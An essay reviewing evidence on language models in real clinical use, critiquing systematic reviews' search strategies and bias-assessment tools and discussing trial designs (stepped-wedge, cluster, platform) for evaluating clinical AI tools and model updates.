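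In a systematic review, researchers search databases with fixed terms and summarise every study that meets their criteria. *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of peer-reviewed studies of language models in live clinical use, published between January 2015 and April 2025. It found four studies. One was Stanford's pilot of drafted replies, and the others covered data extraction at a Chinese hospital, a chatbot that helped nurses at outpatient reception desks, and a GPT-4 app for people in group therapy in Britain.

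Four seems low, because a review by Hu and colleagues from the same year includes 23 studies of drafting tools alone. However, some of those were simulations, which Artsi and colleagues excluded.

Artsi and colleagues' search terms were a bigger obstacle to finding business and information systems studies than their choice of databases. They searched MEDLINE, Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. MEDLINE is a biomedical database, but Scopus and Web of Science also index the leading business and information systems journals. To be found, a paper had to match at least one term in each of four groups, which covered the technology, real-world use, the setting and the type of study. The terms for type of study were "original research", "observational study", "clinical study" and "implementation study", and did not include "field experiment" or "randomised trial".

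The search could miss important later papers. The title and abstract of the six-hospital scribe study match none of the four groups, and those of the Kenyan trial match only the technology group. Repeating the search today could therefore miss the Kenyan trial, the strongest study in the table, unless Google Scholar, which also searches full texts, found it. The peer-review requirement would exclude the scribe study anyway, because it is still a working paper. Economists often circulate their results in that form for years.

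The review also describes some of its four studies inconsistently. Its summary table lists the comparator as "Not reported" for all four, but according to the text, the reception study randomly assigned 2,164 patients to nurses with or without the chatbot, and the therapy study compared the app with standard worksheets. The text also says that Stanford's drafts improved efficiency, but then that time spent on the inbox did not change significantly.

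Artsi and colleagues found the same imbalance in outcomes as in the table above. Studies often measured workflow and experience, but rarely patients' health or the severity of errors. They propose a standard set of measures for future studies that includes both counts of adverse events and the two beliefs in the technology acceptance model, perceived usefulness and ease of use.

Newer reviews are larger but cover different research. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician–Patient Communication*, searched only PubMed/MEDLINE, so they were unlikely to find work in business journals. They included 10 of 312 records, most of which compared replies at a single point in time. In one large study, evaluators judged 45.1% of chatbot replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' replies. The review's abstract reports this as an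 odds ratio of about 9.8, but that is the ratio of the two percentages, and the odds ratio would be about 17. Richter and colleagues conclude that chatbots can improve communication and call for randomised trials to confirm it.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a review of decision support for clinicians by K'Orimba, Mwema and Odawo (2026), searched 11 databases in February 2026 and included 50 studies. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* searched seven databases and kept 41 of 2,342 papers. Searching more databases helps, but a review that selects papers by clinical task can still miss a field experiment on adoption or billing. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) call the existing reviews largely descriptive.

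In the largest review, Chen and colleagues used language models to sort 4,609 studies. They classified 1,857 as simulated scenarios and 1,704 as exam-style tasks. Together these make up 77% of the total, so studies without patients are common in the clinical literature too.

### Why PROBAST is the wrong tool for most deployments

Artsi and colleagues graded their four studies with PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk of Bias Assessment Tool. A prediction model might estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack from age, blood pressure and cholesterol. *Artificial Intelligence for Non-Invasive Prediction of Molecular Signatures in Spinal Metastases* explains that PROBAST is for studies that develop, validate or update such models. Reviewers assess the participants, predictors (the information that goes into the model), outcome and statistical analysis. The same article suggests that judging a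 language model can be analogous to judging a prediction model.

The comparison with clinical trials is reasonable for the data extraction study in China, because every item in a medical record has a right answer. The software extracted 98.72% of structured medication data correctly, but only 77.13% of free text. Reviewers can sensibly ask whether the records were typical and how the researchers established the right answers.

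The analogy doesn't apply to the Stanford pilot, because a drafted reply doesn't predict anything. The clinicians' exhaustion scores might have fallen because the tool helped or because a busy season had ended, and only a comparison group can separate the two. PROBAST has no questions about whether the groups were alike at the start, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, or whether people switched groups. The randomised reception study and the uncontrolled Stanford pilot could therefore receive the same grade.

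Cochrane, the organisation best known for systematic reviews in medicine, recommends one tool for randomised trials (RoB 2) and another for non-randomised comparisons (ROBINS-I), and both include these questions. K'Orimba and colleagues used the Mixed Methods Appraisal Tool, which has separate questions for randomised, non-randomised and qualitative studies. This suits a literature that uses interviews, billing data and trials to study the same product.

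### The argument for trials

A comparison group alone may not be enough, as some of the evidence in Artsi's review shows. In the therapy study, patients who used the app more had better outcomes, which Artsi and colleagues call a strong dose-response relationship. Such a pattern is good evidence that a drug works when a trial assigns doses at random, but these patients chose how much to use the app. Someone whose depression is lifting may find it easier to keep using an app, so recovery could cause use as well as the reverse. Only 19.3% of patients were still engaged by the sixth week, and they were probably not typical.

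Financial interests also affect which results people hear and when. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reported on 22 July 2025 that clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors. The independent trial had enrolled its last patient six days earlier, and its researchers were still phoning participants. A journal accepted the trial's less favourable result more than ten months later. The two studies measured different things and may both be right, but for most of a year a hospital considering such a tool could read only the one funded by the model's maker.

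*Accountability for large language models in health care* calls it unsafe to make the common assumption that software needs less testing if a doctor checks everything, and considers the evidence too thin to justify delegating clinical work broadly. The Kenyan results support that caution, since clinicians there often ignored good warnings. Angus and colleagues mention an older software alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted it without a prior peer-reviewed evaluation, and it turned out to miss many cases and raise many false alarms.

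### The argument against trials for everything

Models change faster than trials finish, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a "temporal benchmark" instead of a fixed estimate of what AI can do. But most of the delay seems to come after the data are collected, rather than from randomisation. In the Kenyan trial, enrolment and follow-up took 14 weeks, and analysis, writing and peer review took another ten months. The Chinese platform experiment lasted two weeks in November 2021 and appeared in an operations management journal in July 2024. An organisation that runs its own trial can act on the results as soon as it has analysed the data.

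A better objection is that some uses are too harmless to justify the expense. If a chatbot reminds people about screening appointments, checking a sample of its messages may be enough. However, the risk isn't always obvious from what the software does. Angus and colleagues give the example of software that schedules operating rooms, which looks administrative but could change how long patients wait for urgent surgery.

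Trials can also give poor information about cost and adoption. The people who join them are often keener than average, and researchers may provide more support than a hospital would. Duke learned from ordinary use that searching a patient's whole record cost more than ten times as much as searching the last 30 days. The rollout in six hospitals included specialists who hardly used the scribe, which a hospital needs to know when deciding how many licences to buy.

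Studying rare events in healthy people may require more participants than researchers can enroll. Angus and colleagues cite a study of whether a smartwatch could detect an irregular heartbeat, which enrolled more than 400,000 people even though it had no control group.

### Evidence that rises with risk

The Peterson Health Technology Institute, an American organisation that evaluates health technology, set out a middle position in February 2026. Its paper reports on a workshop where leaders from health systems, insurers, developers, investment firms and federal agencies discussed mental health chatbots and software that adjusts blood pressure drugs with little or no human involvement.

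PHTI recommends requiring more evidence as clinical risk rises. If blood pressure software only assists a clinician, a retrospective review of whether its advice was appropriate may be enough. Software that starts treatment by itself may need monitoring from the outset and a minimum level of safety. PHTI also wants developers to compare AI with the care patients get now, since only about half receive the care guidelines recommend. Just one in four Americans with high blood pressure has it under control, so software that achieved one in three would be an improvement, even though ideal care would do better.

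Most of the organisations in the table would fail this seemingly lenient test, because showing that a tool is better than current care requires measuring current care. Stanford and Duke had no comparison group, and Included Health reports no accuracy score for the staff its assistant partly replaced. PHTI also prefers clinical outcomes to process measures, which would rule out most of the business studies and several of the trials.

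Current care can be too easy a comparison, however. The PreA study compared its reports with referrals that gave only a patient's age and sex. PHTI suggests that hospitals with few resources may accept weaker evidence when the alternative is clearly worse, which is reasonable for patients who would otherwise see nobody. But trials are still possible where the alternatives are poor. The most rigorous study in the table took place in clinics where most patients never see a doctor, although it needed funding from a foundation.

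A standard based only on clinical risk would also require little testing of AI scribes. They may pose a small risk to each patient while adding 6% or even 20% to what physicians bill, which gives insurers good reason to want a trial.

Participants in the workshop disagreed about how much evidence to require. They thought it might be infeasible to run a randomised trial of every model, let alone every version. One proposal was to validate a principle, such as safe adjustment of medication, after which later products using the same logic would only have to show that they conform to it. This could work for fixed dosing rules, but it is hard to say what "the same logic" means for a language model, because a new model can respond differently to an identical prompt. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers can't tell whether clinicians or investors argued for lighter requirements.

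### Rollouts that are also trials

Much of this disagreement disappears if hospitals randomise the rollouts they are planning anyway. One way is a stepped-wedge trial like Wisconsin's. With three groups of clinics, the schedule might look like this:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Group B | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
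| Group C | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

In months 2 and 3, researchers can compare clinics that have the tool with clinics that don't. They can also compare each clinic with its own past. The analysis has to adjust for the month, because more clinics have the tool in later months. If month 4 falls in flu season, a simple comparison of visits with and without the tool would make the effects of flu look like effects of the tool.

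The six-hospital network gave its scribe to 1,868 physicians in stages. If it had chosen the order by lottery, which would have required few extra resources, Aslim and colleagues could have analysed a trial 28 times the size of Wisconsin's, without having to wonder why some physicians got the scribe first.

Once the last group has the tool, there is nobody left to compare with, so the design can't measure effects that take a year to appear. Each step should also last longer than the outcome takes to appear. A one-month step is long enough to count repeat visits within two weeks, but not to see whether a patient's diabetes improves. Since each step exposes more patients, someone must have the authority to halt the rollout. In Kenya, the monitoring board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could have recommended stopping.

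When a hospital can't delay anyone's access for long, or needs a comparison that lasts, it can randomise clusters, meaning whole groups of patients who share a clinician or clinic. Agweyu and colleagues did this within normal operations by switching AI Consult on or off according to which clinician logged in. They planned for about 90 patients per clinician and multiplied their sample size by 1.5. The formula for clustered samples shows what that assumes:

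1 + (90 − 1) × ρ = 1.5, so ρ ≈ 0.006

where ρ is the correlation between patients of the same clinician. Randomising the 16 clinics would have done more to prevent colleagues from learning from one another. But each clinic had about 584 patients in the analysis, and with the same correlation the multiplier would be 1 + 583 × 0.0056, or about 4.3. The trial would have needed almost three times as many patients for the same precision.

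With so few clusters, chance can also leave the groups unequal, as it did across the clinics in Nairobi. At UCLA, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* used a form of randomisation that balanced the groups on time spent on notes, burnout and clinic days per week. A hospital could balance its groups by clinic in the same way.

### Keeping a trial going when the model changes

A platform trial, one of the newer designs that Angus and colleagues recommend considering, can continue when the vendor releases a new model, because researchers can add and drop versions along the way. Some clinicians might start with version 1 while others work without AI. When version 2 arrives, the researchers randomise clinicians among all three options, then drop version 1 once they know enough about it. They should compare clinicians using version 2 only with those working during the same months, because patients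 and staff may have changed since the trial began.

Scribe companies already do something similar on a small scale. According to Aslim and colleagues, Abridge has licensed clinicians compare notes from its new and current models before each release, without knowing which model wrote which. Its statistical method lets it check the results as often as it likes and stop early without raising the risk of a false positive. The same method could solve the problem of flexible sample size in Burtch's experiment. Abridge then releases the new model to a small group of trained early adopters. If it instead gave the model to a randomly chosen half of the trained volunteers, it would have a randomised trial of the update in real care.

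Measuring patients' health takes too long to repeat for every model update. To rule out a rise in treatment failure from 2.0% to 2.5%, Penda would need about 18,400 patients per group, or 46 weeks at the trial's rate of enrolment. This assumes the usual 80% power and the same allowance for clustering. Blind ratings of treatment decisions would be faster. If physicians find errors in half of all visits, about 2,400 visits per group would be enough to rule out a rise of five percentage points. Penda's deployment study had more ratings than that in total.

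But the ratings would have to be more consistent than they were in that study. In a test of whether an update is no worse than the version it replaces, disagreement among raters makes real damage harder to detect. With agreement as low as Penda's, a five-point rise in treatment errors might look like a rise of only two or three points, and the update would pass.
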